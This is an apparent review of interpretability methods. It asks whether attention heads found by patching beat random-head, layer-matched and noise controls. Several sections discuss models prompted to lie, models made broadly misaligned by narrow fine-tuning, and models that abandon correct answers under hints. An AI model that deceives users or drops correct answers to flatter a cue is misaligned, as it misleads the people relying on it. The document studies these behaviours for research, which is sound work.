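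Heads in an early layer can still have a specific role. In DistilGPT2, three of the five selected heads were also in layer 0, but ablating the selected heads hurt copying much more than addition, and no random set of heads produced as large a difference.

### Floors for different set sizes, measures and tests

The floor for fifty heads can't be inferred from the floor for five. Saha Roy measured removal and restoration for sets of 3 to 100 heads. The removal score is the fraction by which removing the heads reduces the model's preference for the letter it wrote, so a score above 1 means that the preference reversed. For restoration, Saha Roy copied the heads' outputs into a run on another patient's summary and measured how much of the original preference came back. The table gives the results for the first letter of a diagnosis code.

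| Heads in the set | Removed: top-ranked | Removed: random | Removed: bottom-ranked | Restored: top-ranked | Restored: random | Restored: bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 0.67 | 0.00 | −0.28 |
| 40 | 1.24 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.09 | 1.57 | 0.96 | 0.09 | −0.33 |

The random floor rises slowly as more heads are removed, and for the later characters of a code it reached 0.26 with 100 heads removed. The bottom-ranked heads are a more demanding control. Removing the 100 lowest-ranked heads did almost as much damage as removing the 100 highest-ranked, although a comparison with random heads alone would have made the top 100 look unique. Saha Roy attributes this to heads with large general effects, which tend to fall in the ranking when neutral-position scores are subtracted.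 The restoration test separated the top-ranked heads from the bottom-ranked ones at every set size.

These random sets matched the selected sets only in number of heads. None of the 40 top-ranked heads was in the first 12 of the model's 40 layers, and 24 were in layers 24 to 31, so random heads drawn from the same layers might have given a higher floor.

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, plotted the random-head floor against the number of heads patched. They told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about simple facts and copied heads' average outputs from the lying runs into honest ones, adding heads in order of their individual effects. A handful of heads recovered most of the shift towards lying, while random sets of every size from 1 to 30 had almost no effect. Such a curve helps show whether the selected heads' advantage depends on one convenient set size.

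The measure and the type of prompt can change the floor as much as the size of the head group does. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, gave 32 arithmetic word problems to Qwen2.5-0.5B. They copied heads' outputs from runs with step-by-step reasoning into runs without it. They then selected heads by two measures: how close the model's whole output came to that of the reasoning run, and how much of the right answer's lead over the next-best token the copying restored. As a control, they replaced the real activations with random numbers and selected the heads where this noise worked best. They then zeroed each group of heads on three kinds of prompt. The table gives the number of problems, out of 32, that the model still solved.

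| Heads zeroed | Bare equation | Word problem, direct answer | Word problem, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Selected by whole output | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Selected by answer's lead | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Selected with noise, by whole output | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Selected with noise, by answer's lead | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Random | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Zeroing random heads did not lower the score on bare equations, but it halved the score on direct answers, and with step-by-step reasoning the model solved nine fewer problems. On direct answers, zeroing the selected heads instead of random ones lowered the score by only one or two more problems, which means little with 32 problems. With step-by-step reasoning, the gap was ten or twelve problems, which is too large to dismiss.

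The heads selected with noise set a harder standard than random heads, because they went through a similar search to the properly selected heads. On the first two kinds of prompt, removing them did about as much damage as removing the properly selected heads. Without them, the model solved 4 or 9 of the step-by-step problems, depending on the measure used to select them. Dura and colleagues suggest that selecting with noise picks out heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. Since they selected and tested heads on the same problems, this control is a fairer comparison than random heads.

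Random heads can also look nearly as good as a circuit in one test and much worse in another. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that Llama-3.2-1B uses to classify the sentiment of a text as positive, negative or neutral in Indonesian and four regional languages. Their circuits contained about 63 of the model's 512 heads. They tested each circuit first by replacing all the other heads with their averages, and then by replacing only the circuit's heads. They ran both tests on an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit.

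The first column of results below is the accuracy of random guessing among three labels divided by the model's accuracy on a separate test set.

| Language | Kept by guessing | Kept with only random heads | Kept with only the circuit | Lost without random heads | Lost without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 45% | 43% | 81% | 14% | 53% |
| Acehnese | 64% | 61% | 88% | 18% | 38% |
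| Buginese | 85% | 88% | 103% | 2% | 17% |
| Javanese | 60% | 57% | 83% | 21% | 43% |
| Minangkabau | 64% | 62% | 91% | 16% | 35% |

Nur'aini and colleagues attribute the random heads' scores in the keep test to redundancy and self-repair. Guessing is a simpler explanation, and it predicts each score to within about three points. On Buginese, the full model was right only 39% of the time, so a model that only guesses would keep most of that accuracy. A random floor of 88% therefore need not mean that random heads can do the task.

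The two tests diverged further with zeros in place of averages. Across the five languages, the model kept an average of 56.7% of its accuracy with only the circuit and 54.6% with only random heads. Guessing would keep 64% on average, so zeroing seven eighths of the heads seems to have broken the model both times. Removing heads still separated the circuit from random heads, with a loss of 34.6% for the circuit and 19.3% for random heads. When a keep test has a high floor, subtracting the guessing level from the score would make the comparison clearer, just as the restoration score subtracts the corrupted run.

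### Controls for what the patch inserts

Comparing selected heads with random heads tests whether the choice of heads matters, but not whether the content of the patch matters, because a selected head might respond to any foreign activation. Merrill and Srivastava therefore used two further controls alongside their random and layer-matched heads.

The first control kept the selected heads but shuffled the donors, the runs that supply the replacement outputs. Instead of outputs from an honest sentence, the heads received outputs from deceptive sentences in unrelated reasoning, averaged over ten donors. If any replacement lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence as much as the honest outputs did, the patch would merely be disturbing the model. The honest outputs had a larger effect in all four models.

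The second control leaves the heads' outputs in place and adds the average difference between deceptive and honest outputs from unrelated examples. In most of the models, this lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence by 1.1% to 21.1%. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, it lowered the probability by 50.6% on the four situations that Merrill and Srivastava had not used to select heads. The real patch lowered it by 77.3% there, and patching random or layer-matched heads lowered it by about 27%. The real patch's advantage is therefore about 50 points over random heads and about 27 points over this control. Only the 27-point advantage can support a claim that the honest content is responsible.

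Patching in activations from a different question tests whether they carry the behaviour or the details of one problem. When Dura and colleagues patched in step-by-step activations from a different word problem, the model still shifted towards step-by-step behaviour, though less than with activations from the same problem. The heads therefore carry both problem-specific information, such as the numbers, and information that applies across problems.

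The same reasoning applies to the text a head reads. When Qwen3-14B chooses between two similar diagnosis codes, head 11 of layer 30 puts 33% of its attention on earlier mentions of the rejected code, compared with 2% for random heads. Saha Roy blocked the head's attention to those mentions, and its whole effect on the choice disappeared. Blocking its attention to matched positions elsewhere removed none of the effect. Replacing the earlier mention in the text also weakened the model's choice, with no detectable difference between using a filler and using another code. The position clearly matters, but the experiment does not establish that the head responds to the identity of the rejected code.

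Gandikota and colleagues built this kind of control into their prompts. They designed each pair of images and questions so that a patch would produce a different letter depending on whether it carried the other run's answer, the location of a panel, the question or the arrangement of shapes. Their random floors were so close to zero because an arbitrary disturbance rarely produces one particular letter. The design also let them identify what the 16 heads carry. Copying the heads' outputs moved the location, but when the heads attended as before and took their content from the other image, the answer stayed the same in 95.4% of cases, so these heads pass on where the answer is and other heads read the letter.

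## Two published localizations checked against random heads

Two studies from October 2026 report their random controls in enough detail for a reader to check the random-head floor. One looks for heads behind broad misbehaviour after narrow training, and the other looks for heads that make a model give up a right answer because of a hint.

### Misalignment in three fine-tuned models

Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the attention heads behind this effect in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B. They fine-tuned one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme-sports recommendations.

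A misaligned answer can begin with almost any word, so no pair of tokens can define an answer direction, and Haseeb and Tahir built one from whole answers. They had 69 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer, and used 50 to find heads, 10 for intermediate checks and 9 for the final test. For each of the 50, they ran the fine-tuned model over both answers and averaged the residual stream across the tokens of each answer. The misalignment direction $v$ is the misaligned average minus the aligned average, averaged over the 50 prompts.

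To score a head, they copied its output from the fine-tuned model into the original one, the base model, at every token of the same prompt. The behaviour to restore here is misalignment, so the fine-tuned model supplies the clean run and the base model the corrupted one. The score is

$$R_h = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\cos(r_i^{\text{patched}}, v) - \cos(r_i^{\text{base}}, v)\right]$$

where $r_i$ is the base model's residual stream after layer 23 at the last token of prompt $i$, with and without the patch.

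They chose layer 23 because the base and fine-tuned models differed most there, or nearly so, on the ten validation prompts. Adding $v$ to the residual stream at that layer also produced more misaligned answers, 17 of 20 instead of 12 in the medical model and 48 of 80 instead of 30 in the sports model. The choice limits the search to the 368 heads in earlier layers and excludes the other 208, however much they mattered.

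Heads 1 and 4 of layer 21 and head 3 of layer 18 appeared in the top five of all three models. Two random lists of $K$ heads out of $N$ share $K^2/N$ heads on average, a formula that *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies to heads for flattery and for lying. Two random lists of five from 368 heads would share 0.07 heads on average, and three would share 0.001. All the listed heads are in layers 17 to 22, but even if the lists were drawn only from the 96 heads in those layers, three lists would share only 0.014 heads on average.

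Luck doesn't explain the overlap, but the three lists are not independent. The models started from the same weights, and the researchers built all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written. The shared heads may be ones that any fine-tuning of this model changes.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that circuits made of heads and MLP layers overlapped heavily, even between unrelated tasks. With one of the two search methods, removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points less than removing the task's own. Most of the shared components were MLP layers, but in Llama-3.2-3B they also included three heads that seemed to have general roles.

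Haseeb and Tahir trained a fourth model on harmless medical advice. When they replaced the outputs of the medical model's five heads with the base model's outputs in this harmless model, its preference for the misaligned answers barely moved (from −0.151 to −0.147). The harmless training therefore did not change that preference through these heads. It may still have changed the heads in other ways, and only ranking the harmless model's own heads would show whether the same three come first.

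### The five-head score as a share of the gap

Next they patched each model's five selected heads into the base model together, on the ten validation prompts. As a control, they did the same with one random set of heads from the same layers. Dividing these scores by the gap between the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompts expresses them as shares of that gap.

| Fine-tuned model | Gap at layer 23 | Selected heads | One random set | Share of gap, selected | Share of gap, random |
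|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.0761 | 0.0164 | 0.0029 | 22% | 4% |
| Financial | 0.0867 | 0.0420 | 0.0047 | 48% | 5% |
| Sports | 0.0731 | 0.0380 | 0.0022 | 52% | 3% |

The selected heads scored 6, 9 and 17 times as high as the random ones. But one random set can't show how much random sets vary, and beating a single set gives a p-value of 0.5. The gaps are also small in absolute terms. If the residual stream started at right angles to $v$, a gap of this size would mean fine-tuning rotated it by four or five degrees.

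### The test on generated answers

Haseeb and Tahir's final test checked whether such a small turn affects what the model writes. They generated 16 answers to each of the nine remaining prompts, or 144 per condition. While a fine-tuned model wrote, they replaced the outputs of its five selected heads with those of the same heads in the base model, run on the same text. They repeated this with ten random sets of heads, matched by layer and excluding the selected ones.

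A DeepSeek model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. The usual coherence threshold is 50, as in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), so these rates are not directly comparable with those of other studies.

| Fine-tuned model | Misaligned answers, unmodified | Selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced | Selected minus random, in points (95% interval) |
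|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | −10.6 (−20.2 to −1.7) |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | −42.8 (−53.9 to −31.9) |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | −31.5 (−44.7 to −19.7) |

An incoherent answer cannot count as misaligned, so an intervention that garbled the text would also have lowered these rates. But coherent answers became more common in all three models, rising from 113 to 132 of 144 in the sports model.

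Each selected set left fewer misaligned answers than any of its ten random sets. With only ten random sets, no model's p-value could have fallen below 0.05, however large the effect. Ten more random sets would have made that possible but required 1,440 more answers per model. The agreement between the three models strengthens the evidence, but they are not three separate tests because they share the prompts and most of the selected heads.

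Having only nine prompts is a more serious limit. Each prompt supplies 11.1% of the answers, so the medical model's 10.6-point advantage over random heads is smaller than one prompt's share. Random heads also produced a third of that model's reduction. The financial and sports results are much safer, because erasing either advantage would take a complete reversal on at least three prompts.

The nine prompts also draw out more misalignment than most. On 168 prompts unrelated to the training topics, the unmodified models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, about two thirds of their rates on the nine. This is probably because the medical model wrote both answers in every pair, so the benchmark could not include a prompt on which that model never gave a misaligned answer.

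Other recent work gives more reason to test widely. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the prompts, and researchers should measure changes against matched harmless controls. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is considerably more brittle than earlier studies implied and may partly reflect quirks of the training data. Haseeb and Tahir trained each of their models only once, so it is unknown whether a second run would lead to the same heads.

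### Why this movement score held up

The ranking score measures residual movement, which predicted the answer poorly in several earlier examples. This version counts only movement along one direction and keeps its sign, as DLA does. The direction came from the contrast under study, and steering along it made the models behave worse.

The score alone would still not have been enough. As Haseeb and Tahir point out, the direction contains every average difference between the misaligned and aligned answers, including style and subject. A head could therefore score well by changing the tone of an answer. Tone is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because replacing the heads reduced the number of generated answers that the judge rated as harmful.

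The internal score and the behavioural effect were also both smallest in the medical model, where the five heads closed 22% of the gap and replacing them removed 41% of the misaligned answers. In the other two models, the heads closed about half of the gap, and replacing them removed about three quarters of the misaligned answers. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, but a score unrelated to behaviour would match it only by chance.

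Finally, Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the three shared heads serve the same function in each model. They replaced the heads' outputs in one fine-tuned model with those from another and measured the preference for the misaligned answer over the aligned one. On average, the transplanted outputs reproduced between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own heads.

Some of these percentages come from dividing by very small gaps. In the medical model, the three heads' own effect on the preference averaged only 0.057. On one prompt the effect was about 0.02, and the sports model's outputs "recovered" 273% of it. Dividing the average change by the average gap lowers the result for this pair of models from 119% to about 96%. The experiment also had no random control, so it does not show how far three arbitrary heads would have moved the preference.

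### Hints that flip an answer

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) scored heads by behaviour from the start. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that hinted at a wrong option. The cue could be a remark such as "I think the answer is B", an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or an earlier copy of the question with the wrong label. A question counts as a "flip" if the model answers it correctly without the cue but chooses the cued option with it.

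They copied each head's output at the last token from the run without the cue into the run with it, and scored the head by the share of flips that returned to the right answer. Like accuracy, this score counts only answers that change. They ranked the heads in a band of middle and late layers, then patched the top eight together on other flips.

The eight heads reversed 92% of flips in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was more spread out across heads, and the top eight reversed only 44%. In Llama, two of every ten test flips had also been used to select the heads, and in all four models a test flip could share its question with a selection flip that used a different cue.

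The 8% figure understates how much scores vary between random sets. Gupta and colleagues drew a new random set for every flip, so each control score is an average over about 150 different sets, and 8% is the highest of these averages. A strong random set would have been used for only one flip, so it would have had little effect on the average.

In the smaller Gemma-2-2b, they also scored 30 fixed random sets of seven heads on the same flips. These sets reversed 4% of flips on average, but the best reversed 29%. Suppose 29 of the sets reversed 3% each and one reversed 29%, which also averages about 4%. If a researcher instead drew a new set for each of 150 flips and repeated this 30 times, the highest of the 30 averages would be only about 7%, and the researcher could not tell from it that a single random set can reach 29%.

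The seven selected heads in Gemma-2-2b reversed 89% of those flips, three times as many as the best random set, so the finding holds (p = 0.03). The comparison somewhat favours the selected heads, because Gupta and colleagues chose them using the same flips. On new flips, the selected heads reversed 80% and the one random set tested reversed none.

Gupta and colleagues also left out one type of cue at a time, choosing eight heads using the other three types and patching them on flips caused by the fourth. The heads reversed 81% to 98% of these flips in Llama-3.1-8B and 60% to 75% in Gemma-2-9B, while random sets of heads averaged 1% to 6%. This is a stronger test than using ordinary held-out data, because the type of cue was also new.

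The strongest heads, head 24 of layer 17 in the Llama-3 family and head 19 of layer 18 in OLMo-2, are also the ones Sun and colleagues found when they studied persuasive passages. The two groups used different prompts and scores, so their agreement is evidence beyond what a comparison with random heads can provide.

### Two controls that weakened a claim

Gupta and colleagues divided their heads into "readers", which attend mostly to the letter of the cued option, and "writers", which restore many answers when patched but attend mostly to other tokens. The obvious interpretation is that readers detect the hint and pass it to writers, which push the model towards the wrong option.

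In a test of this path in Gemma-2-2b, patching three readers reversed 17 of 76 flips. When three writers were held at their values from the run with the cue, the same patch reversed only 1. By itself, this looks like clear evidence that the readers act through the writers.

They then repeated the test with three random heads from the same band of layers. These reversed 10 flips, but only 3 when the writers were held fixed. The writers therefore pass on the effects of other heads in the band too, so the researchers concluded that the path is not specific to the readers. The floor in this band also seems high, because three random heads reversed 13% of the flips, more than the 8% maximum for eight random heads in the larger models.

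Gupta and colleagues made a second claim, about how training changes the cue's effect. Developers often train a chat model on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO) and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In 12 of 13 comparisons, the cue raised the probability of the wrong option more after the reinforcement learning stage than before it. To locate this change, they ran each version of a model with the other version's attention patterns from the same prompt in six chosen layers. They scored each swap by the share of the difference in the cue's effect that it closed, which is a restoration score that compares two versions of a model instead of two prompts. Swapping the patterns in the six layers just below the readers gave scores of 0.72 and 0.73 in Tulu-3-8B, one for each direction of the swap, and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo-2-7B.

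They had required in advance that these six layers move more than twice as much of the difference as the strongest control that contained none of them and no reader layer. Tulu-3-8B failed this test. Random sets of layers that included layer 17, which contains the main writer head, moved 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference, as much as the six chosen layers.

They then ran a second set of controls. Layer 17 alone moved 0.68 and 0.64, and layer 17 together with the six layers moved 0.88 and 0.89. The joint effect is far below the sum of the separate effects, so much of what the six layers change probably reaches the answer through layer 17. The researchers also drew 20 new random sets for each model, this time excluding the six layers, the reader layers and the writer layer. None moved as much as 0.3 in either direction.

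These new controls test a narrower claim. Excluding the layers that compete with the chosen ones is bound to lower the floor. The results are still good evidence that the change lies in the part of the network that contains the readers and writers, but they are little evidence that the six layers are special within it. Gupta and colleagues draw roughly this weaker conclusion, and they disclose that they discovered the role of layer 17 on the same questions they used for the second round. They also list 13 rules they had set in advance that their results did not meet.

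Comparison with random heads showed another limit when Gupta and colleagues moved beyond multiple choice. On open trivia questions where the user stated a wrong belief, the selected heads reversed 15.6% of flips in Gemma-2-2b, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random sets. In Llama-3.1-8B, the selected heads reversed 4 of 56 flips, one more than the best random set. The writer heads alone reversed 10, so including the reader heads made the patch less effective.

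### What each study should have added

The misalignment study used fixed random head sets matched by layer, which are the better kind, but it used too few sets and too few prompts. The cue-following study had more test cases and models and chose its rules in advance, but its main control did not match the random sets by layer or show how much results varied between them.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) partly fill the second gap in a follow-up, *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They patched small sets of these heads and compared them with fixed, layer-matched random sets. The selected heads reversed 82% of flips in Gemma-2-2b and 65% in Llama-3.1-8B, while the best of three random sets reversed 7%. Three sets are too few to show how much random sets vary. If one random set in 30 can reverse 29% of flips, three random sets will miss it about nine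 times out of ten.

The cue-following study should have scored at least 20 fixed sets per model, and preferably hundreds. Scoring 100 sets on 150 flips takes 15,000 short runs, one per flip for each set. The path test should have used several random trios instead of one. It also needed a control for the heads held fixed, since holding any three later heads at their old values might block part of a patch's effect. The second round of layer controls should have used new questions.

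Haseeb and Tahir could have measured the floor for their internal score with little compute, because the score requires no generated text. A thousand random sets on ten prompts take 10,000 short runs per model. Generating answers takes more compute, but they could have tested the medical result properly with 20 random sets on more of the 168 prompts, excluding any used to find the heads.

Ranking the heads of the harmless medical model by the same procedure would have been the most informative addition. If heads 1 and 4 of layer 21 and head 3 of layer 18 also ranked highest there, the overlap between the three misaligned models would reflect how this model responds to fine-tuning in general. Otherwise, the overlap would be much better evidence of a mechanism for misalignment.

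## What a restoration score above the floor does and does not show

Suppose restoring one head's clean output closes 40% of the gap in the name task, no layer-matched random head closes more than 5%, and both results hold on new prompts. Then the head matters for the behaviour on prompts like these. Stronger claims each need their own experiment.

| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The head carries the information that the answer is "Mary" | Checking that the patched model gives the other run's answer, not just a different one |
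| The head performs the calculation | Moving its output to a prompt that calls for a different calculation |
| The head is the only route to the answer | Searching for other components that can do the task |
| Editing the head will control the behaviour | Making the edit, at this head and at others |

### Four kinds of evidence about a head

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) ran four tests on attention heads in instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts required one-step calculations of five types: arithmetic, comparisons, dates, clock times and digit properties.

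1. **Necessity.** Quirke zeroed a head at every token position and measured how far the right answer's log-probability fell. The search favoured heads that damaged one type of prompt much more than any other.
2. **Readable information.** A simple classifier tried to identify the type of prompt, or the operation it called for, from the head's output.
3. **Repair.** Quirke zeroed the head again, then put its original output back at the prompt's tokens only or at the answer's tokens only. The score is the share of the damage that this repairs.
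4. **Transfer.** Quirke copied the head's output from a prompt that calls for one operation, such as adding times, into a matched prompt that calls for another, such as subtracting them. If the output carries the operation, the model should now add.

An ordinary restoration score falls between repair and transfer. It uses an output from another prompt, but the two prompts usually require the same calculation, so a head can score well by passing on a detail such as a name.

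In Qwen, zeroing the five heads most specific to clock times lowered the right answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats, which cuts its probability to about 15% of what it was. The same ablation lowered it by at most 0.486 nats on other types of prompt. When Quirke ablated only the leading head of the five, head 0 of layer 0, restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 0.82 of the damage, and restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired 0.06. The classifier could also extract task information from the selected heads.

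Quirke then copied the head's output from time-addition prompts into time-subtraction prompts. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which more than triples its probability. This is not good evidence that the head carries the instruction to add, because the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts called for the same operation. The patch probably moved general context, such as the fact that the answer is a clock time. GPT-2 small's layer-0 heads posed a similar problem, since the model needed them for addition as well as copying.

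Other heads gave the same verdict, usually because the transfer did almost nothing.

| Model and prompts | Head | Damage repaired at the prompt's tokens | Change in the source answer's log-probability after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | layer 0, head 0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | layer 0, head 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | layer 8, head 11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
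| Llama, comparisons | layer 6, head 4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | layer 25, head 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | layer 8, head 1 | 0.95 | rose, but the controls rose about as much |

Sets of five heads fared no better on Mistral's dates and comparisons.

### Could the transfer test have found anything?

A test that always fails may be insensitive, so Quirke ran two positive controls. One used a function vector, an average direction computed from worked examples of a task. Adding it to a Qwen prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate on comparisons from 0.267 to 0.800. It had no effect when the prompt specified the opposite comparison.

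For the other control, Quirke trained a tiny transformer three times to add and subtract digits. In one model, a compact internal state determined the operation. Changing that state switched the answer to the other operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random direction. The other two models did not form a strong state of this kind, so Quirke could not use them to test the method.

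Neither control matches the failed transfers, which changed attention heads in a large model while the prompt still contained an explicit instruction to do something else. Other heads could presumably still read that instruction, so one head might carry the operation while the others override its effect. Quirke therefore does not claim that there is no transferable state.

Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type, with 25 questions per type and fixed templates. Most of the transfer results have no confidence intervals.

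In a later experiment on Qwen, Quirke found a direction that clearly separated plus from minus in problems such as (a + b) × c, and added it while the model wrote its answer. The model never gave the answer for the other operation in 32 trials each way, which puts the true rate below about 11% with 95% confidence. One way, the injection barely changed the output, so that half of the result is weaker.

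### Disruption without information

*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) reports a simpler case in Gemma 4 31B. Bektursun took six middle layers of the model, with 192 heads in total, froze their weights, and trained small input and output layers around them to solve puzzles about strings of bits. On associative recall, a memory puzzle, replacing the output of head 2 in layer 27 with its output from a run on different bits lowered accuracy from 94% to 56%. Doing the same with head 5 in that layer did not change accuracy.

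The head clearly matters, but the patched model's answers matched the other run's on only 52% of bits, where chance is 50%. The patch removed the original answer without producing the other run's. A logit difference could make this look like a partial success.

Head 2 was one of four heads that Bektursun singled out. Patching the other three on their own puzzles left accuracy almost unchanged. When Bektursun zeroed everything except the four heads, the error rate was 48–50% on every puzzle, no better than when four random heads were kept. Zeroing only the four raised the error rate from 22–27% to 43–47% on three of the puzzles, but only from 5% to 7% on associative recall. The four heads were therefore important on most of the puzzles but were not enough to solve any puzzle alone. Bektursun suggests that different training runs of the small layers rely on different heads for recall.

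### Other circuits for the same task

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple OR example in which a high score fails to identify the mechanism. Two components, A and B, each copy the same input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, as does one containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring smaller circuits does not help choose between them. Changing one component at a time can show that a circuit is incomplete. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets B to 1, the output becomes 1, which the circuit containing only A cannot explain.

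Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for such alternatives in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit, meaning a set of connections that could do the name task with all the others zeroed, then searched for a second one with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. They shared 96, which is 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits. Both circuits ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt.

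Someone who had found only one of the circuits would have had good reason to call it the mechanism. Each was sufficient, and when Chen and colleagues removed either one and ran the rest of the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly below guessing. So the other circuit did not take over, perhaps because the 96 shared connections were gone or because the rest of the model interfered.

Chen and colleagues argue that many such mechanisms are active during normal operation. Their evidence supports a weaker claim about what parts of the model can do in isolation. In the most extreme case, a circuit of three connections scored 86.7%. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to head 7 of layer 10 and then to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a negative name mover, which pushes against the correct name.

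A likely explanation is that the head, cut off from the inputs that direct its attention, attends about equally to every word and lowers each name's score according to how often the name occurs. "John" occurs twice, so "Mary" ends up with the higher score. If so, the circuit solves the task with a shortcut that the full model does not use.

Their conclusion that no component is essential is also too strong for the name task as a whole. Twenty searches produced circuits with only 11 connections in common, but those 11 alone scored over 90%. Removing the three connections from the circuits already found cut their average accuracy to 52.3%, and new searches that excluded them found no circuit above 80%. Chen and colleagues found good circuits without those connections only after splitting the prompts by the order of the names.

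Different circuits can also perform the same calculation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, changing only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but they worked on one another's tokens. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. However, the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable, so researchers have to test this case by case.

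The candidate circuit with the best score is not reliably the best circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four automatic search methods 30 times per task and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. The usual score, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model, was sometimes better for the circuit that did worse on held-out examples.

### An animacy circuit with no backup

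Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, searched for a second circuit and did not find one. They studied how four models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 3 4B, complete sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing. In each model they found a circuit that restored at least 85% of the gap between the two. When they deleted it and searched the remaining connections, the best new circuit restored less than 0.1%.

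Deleting only the 20 highest-scoring connections, or groups of connections, did nearly as much damage, and new searches recovered between 1.6% and 5.6%. No other set of 20 tested did comparable damage.

The contrast with GPT-2's name task is smaller than it looks, because Chen and colleagues also found that the model failed once a circuit was gone. They found alternatives because their search could reuse some of the first circuit's connections, while Punzo and colleagues removed all the connections in theirs. One of the highest-scoring animacy connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer, and most routes through the model may need it. The failed search is therefore good evidence that the behaviour depends on these connections, but weaker evidence that the model has only one route after them. Punzo and colleagues leave open the possibility of a backup spread over many components.

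They also tested the circuits on other sentences and other answers.

| Accuracy | GPT-2 small | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit, new sentences | 95% | 70% | 91% | 33% |
| Circuit, names as answers | 69% | 83% | 89% | 79% |
| Circuit, new sentences and names | 5% | 47% | 17% | 52% |
| Full model, new sentences and names | 86% | 84% | 94% | 94% |

The circuits kept much of their accuracy when only one of the two things changed, except for Qwen's on new sentences, but they failed when both changed. Testing on held-out prompts from the original template could not have shown this.

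### Routes that the model does not normally use

A patch can also succeed by opening a route that plays no part in an ordinary run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when researchers patch a single direction within a component's state. With $v$ as a direction of length 1, the patched state is

$$a^{\text{patched}} = a^{\text{corrupted}} + \left(v \cdot a^{\text{clean}} - v \cdot a^{\text{corrupted}}\right) v$$

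Suppose the state has two numbers. The first is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 in both runs, but raising it would change the answer. Copying the whole clean state into the corrupted run changes only the first number, so the answer stays the same.

Patching only the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives the state (1, 1), because the clean state (2, 0) has a dot product of $\sqrt{2}$ with $v$ and the corrupted state (0, 0) has a dot product of 0. The second number has risen, so the answer changes. The patch used a difference in the first number, which the model ignores, to change the second number, whose effect on the answer the model never otherwise uses. A researcher could easily mistake $v$ for a direction that carries the information.

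Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common inside MLP layers, where many directions have no effect on the layer's output. They found an example in the name task, in a layer that contributes little to the known circuit.

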